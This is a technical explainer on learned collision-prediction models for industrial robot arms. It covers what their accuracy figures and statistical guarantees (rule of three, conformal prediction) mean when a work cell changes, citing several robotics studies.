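# Learned robot collision models when a fixed work cell changes: what they can and cannot guarantee

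## Robot cells, collision checking and the static-cell assumption

A learned collision model is a program that predicts whether a robot arm, in a given pose, would hit something. Engineers usually make one by posing a simulated arm in many thousands of ways, recording which poses collide, and fitting a statistical model to the results. The model answers within microseconds, which appeals to people who write motion-planning software and to those who want a monitor that stops a robot before it hits anything.

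A learned collision model usually describes one work cell as it was when engineers collected the data. Workers later move clamps, swap grippers and enter the cell to clear jams. Anyone who relies on the model for safety then has to determine how far its predictions can still be trusted.

### The work cell

An industrial arm is a chain of rigid links connected by motor-driven joints, with a tool at the end. It usually works alongside other equipment. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, lists typical examples in its technical manual, including conveyors, elevators, worktables with manual or automated clamps, and machines for welding, cutting or inspection. The work cell is the fixed area where the robot works, including all this equipment and the surrounding fences.

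ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the international standard for these installations, defines a robot cell by building on two other terms. A robot and its end-effector (such as a gripper or welding torch) make up a robot system. A robot system together with workpieces, a task program and supporting machinery is a robot application. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* paraphrases the standard's definition of a robot cell as a robot application with safeguards that protect people.

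In collision checking, the scene, E, is everything in the cell that the robot could hit. The robot geometry, G, is the shape of the robot's links, its tool and any object it holds. Objects can move between E and G during ordinary work. For example, a casting on the table belongs to E until the gripper closes on it, when it becomes part of G. So even a "fixed" cell is only roughly fixed. OSHA's manual similarly describes robot motion in general as predictable if the workpiece and the environment stay constant.

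### Configurations and configuration space

*Motion Planning*, a handbook chapter by Kavraki and LaValle, defines a configuration, written q, as a specification of where every point of the robot is. For an arm with rigid links, a complete set of joint angles is enough. Configuration space is the space of all configurations, in which each pose of the whole robot is a single point. The idea comes from Lagrangian mechanics, and the textbook chapter *The Configuration Space* traces its wide use in robot planning to the work of Lozano-Pérez.

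A simple example of an arm is a flat bar, 1 m long and 10 cm wide, that turns about a pivot on a tabletop. Its configuration is one angle, q, so its configuration space is a circle. If a round post 10 cm across stands 80 cm from the pivot in the 90° direction, the bar touches it when the post's centre lies within 10 cm of the bar's centreline (5 cm for half the bar's width plus 5 cm for the post's radius). Near 90° this means 80 · sin|q − 90°| ≤ 10, so in configuration space the post becomes a forbidden arc from about 82.8° to 97.2°.

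The forbidden arc depends on the bar as much as on the post. A bar only 70 cm long would clear the post at every angle, so there would be no forbidden arc. Adding a 20 cm gripper of the same width to the end of that shorter bar would bring the arc back, even with the post unchanged.

A second joint adds a second angle, and the configuration space becomes the surface of a torus. Most industrial arms have six joints, and therefore a six-dimensional configuration space, because a robot needs at least six degrees of freedom to put an object in any position and orientation within its reach. Each obstacle still becomes a forbidden region, the set of all q at which the robot overlaps the obstacle, but usually no simple formula describes the region's boundary. Tabulating the region is also impractical. Steps of 10° per joint require 36⁶ entries, about 2.2 billion, and are still coarse, since a 10°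 step at the shoulder of an outstretched 1 m arm moves the hand about 17 cm. Steps of 1° require about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries.

Motion planners therefore check configurations for collision one at a time instead of using a map of the forbidden region. As the textbook chapter *Motion Planning in Higher Dimensions* explains, each check gives a yes-or-no answer to whether the robot collides in that configuration.

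### How a geometric checker answers

A geometric collision checker uses explicit shapes to compute whether the robot collides with anything. It first uses forward kinematics, applying each joint's rotation in turn from the base, to find the position and orientation of every link. Then it tests the placed shapes for overlap.

Testing every part of a robot against every obstacle in full detail would take too long, so most checkers work in two phases. *Learning-Accelerated Narrow-Phase Collision Detection via Check Ordering for Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for a Franka Panda arm, modelled as nine parts. Each part and each obstacle is a triangle mesh inside a simple box, and the obstacles' boxes sit inside larger boxes, up to one box around them all. In the broad phase, the checker compares a part's box with the larger boxes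 first. If two boxes do not overlap, their contents cannot collide, so the checker skips everything inside the larger box. In the narrow phase, it tests the meshes of the remaining pairs for intersection, triangle by triangle. It can stop at the first hit, but it must clear every remaining pair before it can declare a configuration collision-free.

The Gilbert–Johnson–Keerthi (GJK) algorithm is a neater test for convex shapes. It uses the set of all differences between a point of one shape and a point of the other. The shapes touch or overlap exactly when this set contains zero. Otherwise, the set's distance from zero is the clearance, the shortest distance between robot and obstacle. Checkers that report clearance make it negative when the bodies overlap.

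Programmers seldom write collision-checking code from scratch. Jiang and colleagues used the Flexible Collision Library (FCL), an open-source package, with its default settings. On a laptop processor, checking one configuration took an average of about 34 microseconds for a Panda arm among 50 obstacles and about 246 microseconds for a UR5, a common six-joint arm, among 100 obstacles.

Geometric checkers, often called exact, are exact only for the shapes they are given. Das and Yip (2019) point out in *Learning-Based Proxy Collision Detection for Robot Motion Planning Applications* that on a real robot, the checking cycle also includes reading sensors to locate obstacles. A geometric checker using last month's drawing of the cell will accept a path that runs through a clamp added since then, but it can be given an updated drawing.

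### What the learned model leaves out

The true answer can be written as a function:

c(q; E, G) = 1 if a robot of shape G at configuration q overlaps the scene E, and 0 otherwise.

(A robot can also hit itself. That part of the answer depends only on q and G.)

A typical learned collision model is a function f(q). Its developers choose one scene E₀ and one robot geometry G₀, compute c(q; E₀, G₀) for many sampled configurations q, and fit f to the results. Every training label depends on E₀ and G₀, but the finished model takes only q as input. Using f(q) in place of c(q; E, G) is therefore valid only under the static-cell assumption that E = E₀ and G = G₀, meaning that the scene and robot geometry in use are the ones the model was trained on.

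Papers do not always state the static-cell assumption, but *Rule-Based Interpretable AI for Concurrent Collision Detection in Industrial Robot Manipulators* (Jafarian, Zare and colleagues, 2026) does. Its rule-based model of a UR5 takes only joint angles as input. The paper assumes that the cell stays static during a deployment session and that the robot's collision geometry is known, and it describes both assumptions as standard for fixed industrial cells.

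Suppose the one-joint arm's f is trained with the post at 90°, and the post is then moved to 120°. The correct answer at q = 120° changes from "free" to "collision", but f still returns the same value as before. More training data from the old cell or a larger network cannot fix this, because the correct answer now depends on where the post is, and f takes only q as input.

Some learned models receive a description of the scene along with the configuration. This argument does not apply to these scene-conditioned models, but they raise other questions, chiefly about scenes unlike any in their training data.

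### Why anyone learns such a model

Learned collision models are used to speed up motion planning. Sampling-based planners, the most common kind for arms, pick random configurations, keep the collision-free ones and try to join them into a path. Each join must also be checked, usually at small steps along its length, so a single plan can call the collision checker many times. In their survey *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators*, Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026) put collision checking at up to 90% of planning time. Das and Yip, whose Fastron model retrains itself as obstacles move, report simulation and planning up to ten times faster with a learned model than with standard collision-checking libraries.

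Part of the speed gain comes from leaving E out, so the static-cell assumption is more than an oversight. A geometric checker slows down as the cell fills up. In one of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, the average check took 33 microseconds with 50 obstacles and 52 microseconds with 70. A fixed set of rules or a network of fixed size does the same work per query however many obstacles were in the training scene.

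Exact checking has also been getting faster. *VAMP-MR* (2026), a planner for several arms at once, packs several configurations into the wide registers of one processor core and checks them in parallel, without a learned model. Jiang and colleagues keep the exact mesh tests and use a neural network only to decide which pair to test first, so that the planner finds collisions sooner. This cut the average planning time with one common planner from 0.321 to 0.251 seconds. A wrong prediction from the network slows the planner a little but doesn't change the result of the collision check.

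### From planning aid to safety monitor

A learned model can make two kinds of mistake. In a false-safe error it calls a colliding configuration free. In a false alarm it calls a free configuration colliding. (Machine-learning papers usually say "false negative" and "false positive", with collision as the positive class.)

A planner can tolerate both kinds of error. If a false alarm rejects a usable configuration, the planner samples another. A false-safe error can put a colliding configuration into the draft path, but in the setup Soleymanzadeh and colleagues describe, the final path must pass an exact geometric check before the robot moves.

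A safety monitor checks planned or actual motion and can slow, block or stop it. A learned collision model becomes a safety monitor when its output determines whether the arm may move. A false alarm then causes a needless stop, while a false-safe error lets the arm continue into a fixture or a person unless another safeguard stops it.

Suppose the model gives a probability p that a configuration collides, and let A be the loss from a false-safe error and B the loss from a false alarm. Letting the arm move has an expected loss of pA, and stopping it has an expected loss of (1 − p)B, so stopping is better whenever p > B/(A + B). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a collision is 999 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold drops to 0.001, and the monitor should stop the arm even when a collision is very unlikely. The threshold cannot drop to zero, because the monitor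 would then avoid false-safe errors only by always stopping the arm, and the robot would do no work.

A single accuracy figure combines missed collisions with false alarms. Jiang and colleagues tested their network, with the threshold at 0.5, on pairs of robot links and obstacles where the obstacle was absent from the training data. Accuracy was 92.6%, with 96.5% of the colliding samples flagged and 86.1% of the free ones cleared. These rates are very good for choosing which pair to test first, but a monitor with no second check would miss about one colliding sample in 29. Lowering the threshold would catch more collisions but cause more stops. However, the calculation above relies on p being a fair estimate, and a probability learned in one cell is not guaranteed to be fair in another.

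Engineers use the phrase "collision detection" both for predicting a collision and for noticing one that has happened. A learned collision model predicts collisions ahead of time, from joint angles. Contact detection starts once the robot has touched something. Soleymanzadeh and colleagues list the usual signals: a change in the motors' electrical current, a gap between the measured joint torques and those the controller expected, or a reading from a touch-sensitive skin. None of these needs a map of the scene, so moving a fixture does not cause the errors it causes in the learned model f. But contact detection cannot prevent the first touch, which may itself injure someone if the arm is fast or the tool is sharp. A cell can use both methods, but a good contact detector is not evidence that the predictor works.

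### Two kinds of shift

Machine-learning researchers distinguish two ways the conditions of use can differ from the training data. Let p(q) be how often each configuration q comes up.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(q) changes, but the correct answer c(q) for each input stays the same. For example, a new task program keeps the arm all day in a corner of the cell that supplied only a small fraction of the training samples.

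In concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. For example, if a fitter moves a clamp 10 cm towards the robot, some joint angles that cleared the clamp yesterday now drive the gripper into it. Das and Yip describe this case as a dataset "with labels that change over time".

Whether the moved clamp counts as concept shift or covariate shift depends on the model's input. For f(q), it is concept shift, because the same q now has a different correct answer. For a scene-conditioned model that receives an accurate description of the new scene, it is covariate shift, because the input has changed but the correct answer for that input has not. When the arm starts working in the neglected corner, more samples from there can fix f, since the function it was trained to approximate is still correct. After the clamp moves, that function is wrong. The arm's new motions into the corner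 would appear in a log of joint angles, but after the clamp moves the robot may run exactly the same program as the day before, and the log would look the same until the gripper hit the clamp.

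## Building a collision model for one fixed cell

A learned collision model makes mistakes even when nothing in the cell has moved. Two systems from 2026 show where those mistakes come from. Jafarian and colleagues built a set of readable rules for one arm among fixed obstacles. *A Physics-Informed Collision Learning Framework for Collaborative Robot Motion Generation* (Cai and Liu, 2026) presents PI-UDF, a neural network for two arms that share a workspace. Both teams trained their models on simulated poses and tested them on new ones.

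### Sampling and labelling the UR5 cell

Jafarian and colleagues sampled 300,000 configurations of a UR5 arm uniformly from each joint's permitted range. Three of the six joints could turn full circle, while the shoulder, the elbow and one wrist joint had narrower ranges. They chose the ranges to keep the arm from hitting itself or the floor, so the model has no training data for poses outside them.

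For each configuration, a physics simulator placed the arm and recorded whether it touched anything. The simulated arm had detailed meshes from the manufacturer's drawings, but each obstacle was a box with its sides parallel to the cell's axes. The model learns from these simplified shapes. If a machine has an open front, for example, its box fills the opening, so the model learns to classify reaching inside as a collision.

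The simulator labelled about 625 configurations a minute, so all 300,000 took about 8 hours. Roughly half of the configurations collided. The team trained the model on 150,000 configurations and kept the other 150,000 for testing.

That covers a six-dimensional space thinly. A regular grid of 150,000 points would have only about seven values per joint, or one every 50° for a joint that turns full circle. A thin post or a narrow gap can easily fall between samples. *Improving Machine Learning-Based Robot Self-Collision Checking with Input Positional Encoding* (Kulecki and Belter, 2025) measured how sample size affects a network that predicts self-collisions for a robot with a six-joint arm. With 100,000 training samples, the network was 1.41 percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data. With 5 million, the gap shrank to 0.05 points.

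### From a random forest to 23 rules

Jafarian and colleagues next trained a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts configurations by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the shoulder angle is below −90°, and each branch ends in the answer "collision" or "free". The trees differ because each is trained on a different random sample of the data. The forest's only inputs were the six joint angles, q1 to q6.

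Each branch of a tree is a rule that predicts a collision if certain conditions hold. A forest contains far too many branches to read, so the team selected rules with a method that Friedman and Popescu published in 2008. It fits a weight for each candidate rule to the training data, with a penalty on the weights' total size that pushes most of them to zero. After the team merged near-duplicates, 23 rules remained. They fit on one page, and the finished system uses them in place of the forest. Training the forest took about two minutes, and extracting the rules took a few seconds more.

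### How large the speed-up is

On one processor core, the rules classified the 150,000 test configurations in 0.61 seconds, or about 4 microseconds each. The simulator took about 96 milliseconds per configuration, so the rules were about 23,000 times faster.

Most of that factor comes from the slow baseline, which Jafarian and colleagues describe as unoptimised. Jiang and colleagues measured 246 microseconds for a standard FCL check of a UR5, on a different computer and in a different scene. The rules would be about 60 times faster than that. At 246 microseconds per check, FCL would label all 300,000 configurations in little more than a minute.

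Other comparisons also give much smaller gains. Kulecki and Belter's fastest network was 6.6 times faster than FCL. *PairwiseNet* (Kim and Park, 2023) timed exact distance calculations for two seven-joint arms. FCL with full meshes took 13.9 milliseconds per pose, while a faster version of the library with simplified meshes took 0.39 milliseconds, so the choice of library and mesh alone changed the exact checker's time by a factor of 35.

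### What a precision of 0.67 means

Recall is the share of colliding configurations that a model flags, so the false-safe rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of flagged configurations that collide. Jafarian and colleagues report a precision of about 0.67 for the rules at high recall. They show recall only on a graph and don't state a false-safe rate.

We can still estimate the false alarms from the precision figure. If the rules catch 95 of 100 colliding configurations, and those 95 make up 67% of everything flagged, then the rules flag about 142 configurations in all, 47 of them free. The data is evenly split between colliding and free configurations, so the rules reject about 47 of every 100 free ones. A program that always answered "collision" would have a precision of 50% on the same data.

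A similar precision can be much less of a problem where collisions are rare. *A neural signed configuration distance function for path planning of picking manipulators* (2025) reports precision of roughly 70% or more, recall above 90% and accuracy of at least 97%. If a model has 70% precision, 90% recall and 98% accuracy, then about 4% of the configurations are collisions, and the model rejects fewer than 2% of the collision-free ones.

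The random forest performed much better than the rules drawn from it. Its area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks colliding configurations above free ones, was close to the perfect score of 1. A forest that Kulecki and Belter trained on six joint angles classified about 96% of their self-collision test set correctly. The low precision therefore seems to come from reducing the forest to 23 rules.

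Jafarian and colleagues consider these false alarms acceptable for motion planning, where they only require extra samples. But if the arm spent its time evenly across the free configurations, a safety monitor using these rules would signal a stop nearly half the time.

### What an engineer can check by reading

The case for the rules is that a safety engineer can inspect them. The paper gives this example, where q2 is the shoulder angle and q3 the elbow angle:

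IF q2 < −90° AND q3 > 45° THEN in-collision (weight 0.83)

According to Jafarian and colleagues, an engineer can confirm from the cell's layout that these angles make the upper arm hit an obstacle behind the robot. The engineer doesn't need a simulator for this and, after the cell changes, can compare the old and new rule files line by line.

Reading a rule can also show that it is too broad. This one covers about 15% of the sampled space and places no limit on q1, the rotation of the base, so it applies whichever way the arm is facing. If the obstacle stands on only one side of the robot, many of the poses that match the rule are collision-free.

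The paper is less clear about how a single rule affects the final answer. It attaches a weight to each rule but also says that the deployed system uses no numerical weights. An engineer would have to find out whether one matching rule is enough to flag a pose.

Missing rules are harder to find than bad ones. Both of the paper's example rules describe collisions, and if the other 21 do too, a configuration that matches none of them counts as free, so an engineer can't see missed collisions just by reading the rules. Suppose an arm hits a shelf whenever q2 + q3 exceeds 100°. The rule "q2 > 50° and q3 > 50°" is correct, so an engineer would approve it, but it misses the collision at q2 = 90° and q3 = 20°. Because each condition concerns a single joint, the rules can follow a slanted boundary only in steps, and a short list allows few steps. To find the gaps, someone has to use a geometric checker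 to test the configurations that no rule flags.

Jafarian and colleagues report that missed collisions cluster around thin clearances. They advise using the rules as a first filter and confirming any planned path with the physics engine before the robot moves.

The rules depend on the static-cell assumption, so engineers must generate a new set if the surroundings change. The paper's defence is that existing safety standards already require formal revalidation when a fixed cell changes. That is reasonable for planned changes, but someone has to notice a change and recognise that it requires revalidation, which may not happen if a cleaner knocks a clamp a few centimetres out of place.

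### PI-UDF: distances between pairs of links

Cai and Liu's PI-UDF predicts clearance instead of a yes-or-no answer. Their cell holds two seven-joint Franka Panda arms with bases 1.16 m apart. A configuration q lists all 14 joint angles, and because the bases are fixed, q determines the clearance between the arms. The model covers only collisions between the two arms, not collisions with tables and fixtures or of an arm with itself.

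The method splits the problem into pairs of links, one from each arm:

D(q) = the smallest d_ij(q) over all pairs (i, j)

Here d_ij is the clearance between link i of the first arm and link j of the second, and D is the clearance between the arms as a whole.

For each q, the program computes the pose of every link by forward kinematics. It then takes a pair of links, i and j, and expresses the pose of j relative to i as 12 numbers, nine for rotation and three for position. It adds 32 numbers for the shape of each of the two links. A network with about 109,000 parameters turns these 76 numbers into a predicted distance. Training adjusts the shape numbers along with the rest of the network. The program repeats this calculation for the other pairs and takes the smallest predicted distance.

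With this approach, the network does not have to learn how joint angles move the arm. Kim and Park (2024) measured the benefit in *Active learning of the collision distance function for high-DOF multi-arm robot systems*. They trained similar networks on two arms, with one network taking joint angles as input and the other taking link positions and orientations. For poses within 10 cm of the point of contact, accuracy was 88.0% with joint angles and 92.9% with link positions and orientations.

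The idea of using link pairs comes from Kim and Park's earlier PairwiseNet, which computes its shape numbers from a cloud of points on each link's surface. Kim and Park trained it on 320 arrangements of two arms, and the same trained model then worked for two, three and four arms in new positions. It works only for link shapes in its training data.

In Kim and Park's test on a million random poses of two arms, PairwiseNet separated collisions from free poses with 99.4% accuracy. To catch every collision in the test set, it had to flag every pose with a predicted clearance below 1.5 cm, which meant rejecting 2% of the free poses. A plain network working from joint angles needed a margin of 21 cm and rejected 32%. Both margins were chosen using the test poses, so other poses could need larger ones.

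### Why uniform sampling fails when contact is rare

Cai and Liu first sampled their two-arm cell uniformly, as Jafarian and colleagues had done with the UR5, but got very different results because two arms 1.16 m apart rarely meet by chance. Only 0.64% of the samples had the arms overlapping or within 5 cm of each other. A set of 100,000 configurations would therefore include only about 640 from which to learn where contact begins. A program that labeled every configuration "free" would be right on more than 99% of such samples, so a model can score well on average while learning almost nothing about collisions.

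In *Neural Minimum-Distance Estimation for Collision-Aware Operation of Multi-Arm Laparoscopy Surgical Robots*, Ghiasi, Roshanfar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on uniformly sampled poses to estimate the minimum distance between two Kinova arms. Its average error on held-out simulated poses was 29 mm. They then measured ten poses of the real arms. In five of them, according to the paper's error table, the arms' centrelines were 110 to 178 mm apart, close enough to call for a warning, but the network predicted 662 to 704 mm. The paper leaves these five poses out of its average relative error of 4.94%. Another of its tables lists measured distances below 200 mm for four of the other five poses, which would make nine missed warnings out of ten.

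The remedy is to collect more samples near the collision boundary, where free configurations meet colliding ones. Researchers have found several ways to do this:

- Cai and Liu set quotas. They sort link pairs into four distance zones: overlapping, up to 5 cm apart, 5 to 20 cm apart, and farther. They keep a random configuration only if at least one of its link pairs falls in a zone that is still short of samples for that pair. In the resulting set of 100,000, more than 98% of the configurations have the arms overlapping or within 5 cm.
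- Kim and Park, in their 2024 paper, let the model guide the search. They train it, sample new configurations where it predicts a clearance near zero, label them with an exact calculation and swap them for randomly chosen old ones. Then they train again, for 20 rounds.
- Zheng and Li (2026), in *Co-SDF*, nudge a configuration at random. If the label changes from free to collision or back, the boundary must lie between the two configurations, so they sample again at the midpoint.

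Uniform sampling sometimes works better than this. About half of the UR5 samples collided, so that model trained on many colliding and collision-free examples. In Kim and Park's setup, where the two arms stood only 0.6 m apart, boundary-focused sampling modestly raised the joint-angle network's accuracy near contact, from 88.0% to 90.2%.

### Making false-safe errors expensive

Cai and Liu also changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. An ordinary loss treats an error of 2 cm the same way whether the prediction is too high or too low. Theirs is, for each link pair:

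loss = λ · |d − d̂| · (1 + 5 · I)

Here d is the true distance and d̂ is the predicted distance. I is 1 for a false-safe error and 0 otherwise. The weight λ falls from 1.5 for overlapping links to 0.1 for links more than 20 cm apart.

Suppose two links overlap by 1 cm, so d = −1. If the model predicts −3, the error is 2 cm and the loss is 1.5 × 2 = 3. If it predicts +1, the error is also 2 cm, but the prediction classifies a colliding pair as free, so the loss is 1.5 × 2 × 6 = 18. Training therefore pushes the model towards predicting a collision when the sign of d is uncertain.

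### The measured false-safe rates

Cai and Liu compared PI-UDF with PairwiseNet, which they had retrained for their own cell, on 2,000 new and deliberately hard configurations. The arms overlapped in 30% of them, were within 5 cm of each other in 50%, and were comfortably clear in only 20%. An exact checker supplied the true distances for 55 link pairs per configuration, or 110,000 in total.

| Model | Training samples | Passes through the data | False-safe rate | Average error below 5 cm |
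|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairwiseNet | uniform | 100 | 100% | 18.33 cm |
| PairwiseNet | boundary-focused | 50 | 16.47% | 2.38 cm |
| PairwiseNet | boundary-focused | 75 | 7.48% | 2.27 cm |
| PI-UDF | boundary-focused | 50 | 6.83% | 2.33 cm |

With uniform samples, PairwiseNet classified every overlapping pair as free. Its area under the ROC curve was still 0.92, so it usually predicted smaller distances for overlapping pairs than for separate ones. But its predictions near contact were far too high, and none for overlapping pairs fell below zero. This result does not contradict the 99.4% accuracy that Kim and Park reported. Their training data included arms as little as 0.1 m apart, which probably supplied many more contacts.

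Better data accounts for most of the improvement. In Cai and Liu's further tests, their special loss lowered the PI-UDF network's false-safe rate by less than half a percentage point, from 7.29% with an ordinary squared-error loss to 6.83%. Even a much smaller network with the ordinary loss reached 7.89%. Cai and Liu suggest that the special loss explains PI-UDF's advantage over PairwiseNet after 50 passes through the data, when PairwiseNet's rate was 16.47%, but PairwiseNet nearly caught up after 25 more passes.

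The 6.83% is a share of overlapping link pairs, and it does not translate directly into a share of colliding configurations. If two pairs overlap in one configuration and the model catches only one of them, it has still caught the collision despite missing half the pairs. But if nine pairs overlap in one configuration and one pair in another, and the model misses only that last pair, it has missed 10% of the pairs and half of the colliding configurations. Someone designing a monitor would need the rate per configuration, which Cai and Liu do not report.

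Adding thousands of well-separated poses to the hard test set would raise the model's overall accuracy but leave the false-safe rate unchanged, because that rate counts only pairs that overlap. The rate also assumes that the model calls a pair free whenever the predicted distance is above zero. A system can require a larger distance, and the controller that Cai and Liu ran on real arms aimed for a clearance of 5 or 10 cm.

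### Errors that remain at thin clearances

PI-UDF's average error near contact is 2.33 cm. An error of that size can turn a 1 cm overlap between two links into a predicted gap, but it doesn't change the collision prediction when the links are 30 cm apart. Any model with small errors in its predicted distance will therefore make most of its wrong collision predictions close to contact.

Kim and Park (2024) tested collision models in a cell that did not change. Their joint-angle network, trained on uniform samples, correctly classified 97.7% of all test poses but only 88.0% of those within 10 cm of the point of contact. Their best model, which combined link positions with boundary-focused sampling, was 98.9% accurate overall and 94.2% accurate near contact. Zheng and Li's model of a seven-joint arm also used boundary-focused sampling, and was 96.7% accurate on random poses with 10 obstacles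 and 95.7% accurate with 20.

Thin clearances matter because much useful work, such as loading a machine or picking parts from a shelf, requires a robot to move close to things. Kim and Park tested their best method on a real Panda arm while a person guided it closely past stationary shelves and tables, and sometimes into them. The model checked the arm's pose 1,000 times a second and was right 95.9% of the time, which left about 3,500 wrong answers in 85 seconds.

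## What tests and proofs guarantee while the cell is unchanged

Several methods turn a model's measured errors into a guarantee about untested poses. All of them depend on assumptions, some of which can fail even if the cell doesn't change.

### What a test without misses proves

Suppose a tester draws n colliding configurations independently at random, and the model flags every one. The model may still miss collisions that the test happened not to include. If its true miss rate is p, it flags all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the miss rate at 95% confidence:

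p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a test with no misses in n colliding configurations bounds the miss rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. The bound is about 1% for n = 300 and 0.1% for n = 3,000. A single miss raises it to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

Bounding the miss rate at one in a million requires testing three million colliding configurations without a miss. Jafarian and colleagues' simulator would need nearly a week to produce that many.

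Only independent tests count towards n. Cai and Liu's 110,000 test pairs came from 2,000 configurations, about 600 of them colliding, so even a perfect score would only have bounded the miss rate per colliding configuration at about 0.5%. The tester must also fix the model and its threshold before the test. If the tester adjusts the threshold until the misses disappear, the model must be tested again on new configurations for the bound to hold.

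### Tested at random, used on a few paths

The rule of three applies to configurations drawn from the same distribution as those in the test. Covariate shift occurs when the distribution in use is different, for example when a tester samples the whole joint range evenly but the working arm repeats a few paths thousands of times.

A trained model normally gives the same answer every time the arm returns to the same pose. Suppose a model misses 0.1% of colliding configurations, and a programmer writes a path on which the arm clips a fixture. If the poses where the arm hits the fixture are among that 0.1%, the model will miss the collision on every cycle.

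Planning software makes this more likely, because it looks for short paths, and short paths run close to obstacles. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Sampling-based Certified Planning with Graphs of Convex Sets*, measured the effect for planners that use convex regions of configuration space. The straight line between any two poses in a convex region stays inside it, so the robot can move freely there if the region is collision-free. The software that builds these regions accepts one after testing random samples inside it. By default, it aims for at most 1% of the region's volume to be in collision, at 95% confidence. By the rule of three, that takes about 300 collision-free samples.

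Xie and Alanwar built a set of regions for a two-armed robot with 14 joints. Where the regions overlapped, 3.2% of random samples collided. A standard planner then used the regions for 29 pick-and-place tasks. In 18 of them (62%), it reported success even though its path drove the arms through the shelves, by up to 91 mm.

The paper gives a short proof of why this happens. If the shortest path through the accepted regions is shorter than every collision-free path through them, it must collide somewhere. The planner's search for short paths therefore leads it to exactly those errors that offer a shortcut. In a simpler experiment with a planar arm, Xie and Alanwar varied only the number of joints. Random samples from the overlaps showed no collisions for arms with up to five joints, but planned paths collided for arms with as few as three joints.

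In the same way, a planner could take shortcuts through configurations that a learned model wrongly classifies as safe. If the monitor uses the same model, it will also classify the resulting path as safe.

Testers can make the test poses more representative by taking them from the paths the robot will run. But neighbouring poses on a path are nearly identical, so 10,000 poses from ten paths are closer to ten independent tests than to 10,000.

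### Correct at every training point

Das and Yip proved that Fastron, their model for scenes with moving obstacles, always ends up labeling every training configuration correctly if training runs for long enough.

Fastron predicts a collision when this sum is positive:

f(q) = Σ αᵢ k(qᵢ, q)

The qᵢ are the training configurations, and k measures how similar two configurations are. Training adjusts the weights αᵢ, correcting one wrong label at a time. Das and Yip define a loss that falls by at least ½ with each correction and cannot fall below a fixed limit, so the corrections must end. The proof requires an invertible similarity matrix. Fastron's choice of k ensures this when the training configurations are all different. In practice, the program can stop before it has corrected every label, because it caps both the number of corrections and the number of configurations with nonzero weights.

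The proof covers only the training configurations. In the one-joint example, the post blocks the arm from 82.8° to 97.2°. If the model is trained at every 20° from 0°, the training angles on either side of the post, 80° and 100°, are both free. The model can then label every training angle correctly and still miss the post completely.

When Das and Yip tested Fastron on other configurations, they found errors. On one arm of a Baxter robot, Fastron was less accurate than a geometric checker that treats the arm's links as cylinders. Fastron's accuracy also fell as the number of moving joints rose from four to seven, which Das and Yip attributed to the larger configuration space needing more data.

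The exact clearance at a sampled pose can be used to prove that the poses between samples are also free of collision. If a 1 m bar is 5 cm from the nearest obstacle, turning it by less than about 2.9° moves every part of it less than 5 cm, so every pose in that range is free. Xie and Alanwar overlap such ranges to check a whole path without gaps. In the same 29 tasks, none of the paths their planner returned failed this check.

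A learned clearance supports this argument only if it is never too large. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024), a paper about representing shapes with neural networks, limits how fast the predicted distance can change. If the prediction changes by at most 1 cm for each centimetre of movement, it can't exceed the distance to the surface the network has learned. But that surface may be in the wrong place. For an ordinary network, finding the exact limit on its rate of change is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network.

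### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on known cases to set a margin for its next prediction. An engineer first collects N calibration cases not used in training and computes a score for each. For a clearance model, the score could be the overestimate, which is the predicted clearance minus the true clearance.

The method assumes that the N old scores and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1, so it is no larger than the k-th smallest old score with probability at least k/(N + 1). To keep the failure rate at or below γ, the engineer chooses

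k = (N + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up.

With 999 calibration cases and γ = 1%, k is 990. If the 990th smallest overestimate is 4 cm, the monitor subtracts 4 cm from every prediction. The corrected clearance will be too large in at most 1% of cases on average. This holds however poor the model is, although a poor model needs a large margin. If k is larger than N, the number of calibration cases, the data cannot provide a finite margin. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 0.1% therefore requires at least 999 calibration cases.

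The guarantee holds only on average, in two senses. First, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) explains that the average is over many possible calibration sets, so any single set may do better or worse. In the example above, the standard deviation across calibration sets is about 0.3 percentage points. Second, and more seriously, the average is also over all poses. If only 1% of poses collide, a margin that fails on 1% of poses could fail on every colliding pose.

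Calibrating on colliding configurations alone solves the second problem, because the guarantee then applies to the miss rate. Feldman and colleagues do something similar for drones. A person watches flights and stops any that look unsafe. The system later warns when the drone comes close enough to a state where the person stopped an earlier flight. This method needs about 25 examples of failure rather than hundreds, but with 25 the formula can't guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 26, or 3.8%. Feldman and colleagues also assume that the set of unsafe states doesn't change over time, and they advise collecting data under the conditions expected in use.

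Other robot monitors are calibrated on successful runs, so their guarantees cover false alarms instead. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) bounds the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful run. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets its alarm thresholds in a similar way. These guarantees help keep a production line moving, but they don't limit missed failures, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy them.

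Both papers calibrate on whole runs because successive readings from a robot depend on one another and so are not exchangeable. Calibrating on whole runs also gives a more useful guarantee. A 0.1% failure rate per run allows up to one failed run in a thousand on average, while the same rate per pose allows a monitor that checks 1,000 poses a second to fail up to once a second on average.

Conformal margins can be much smaller than those based on a safety standard. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses them to predict the space a person near a robot may occupy. The median predicted volume was 7.6 times smaller than with the model in the safety standard ISO 13855, which in this comparison allowed for movement at up to 2 m/s in any direction.

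### Allowing for a bounded shift

If conditions in use differ from those in calibration, the scores are no longer exchangeable. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists changes in the environment, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as common causes of such differences, and acknowledges that its guarantees do not strictly hold in deployment.

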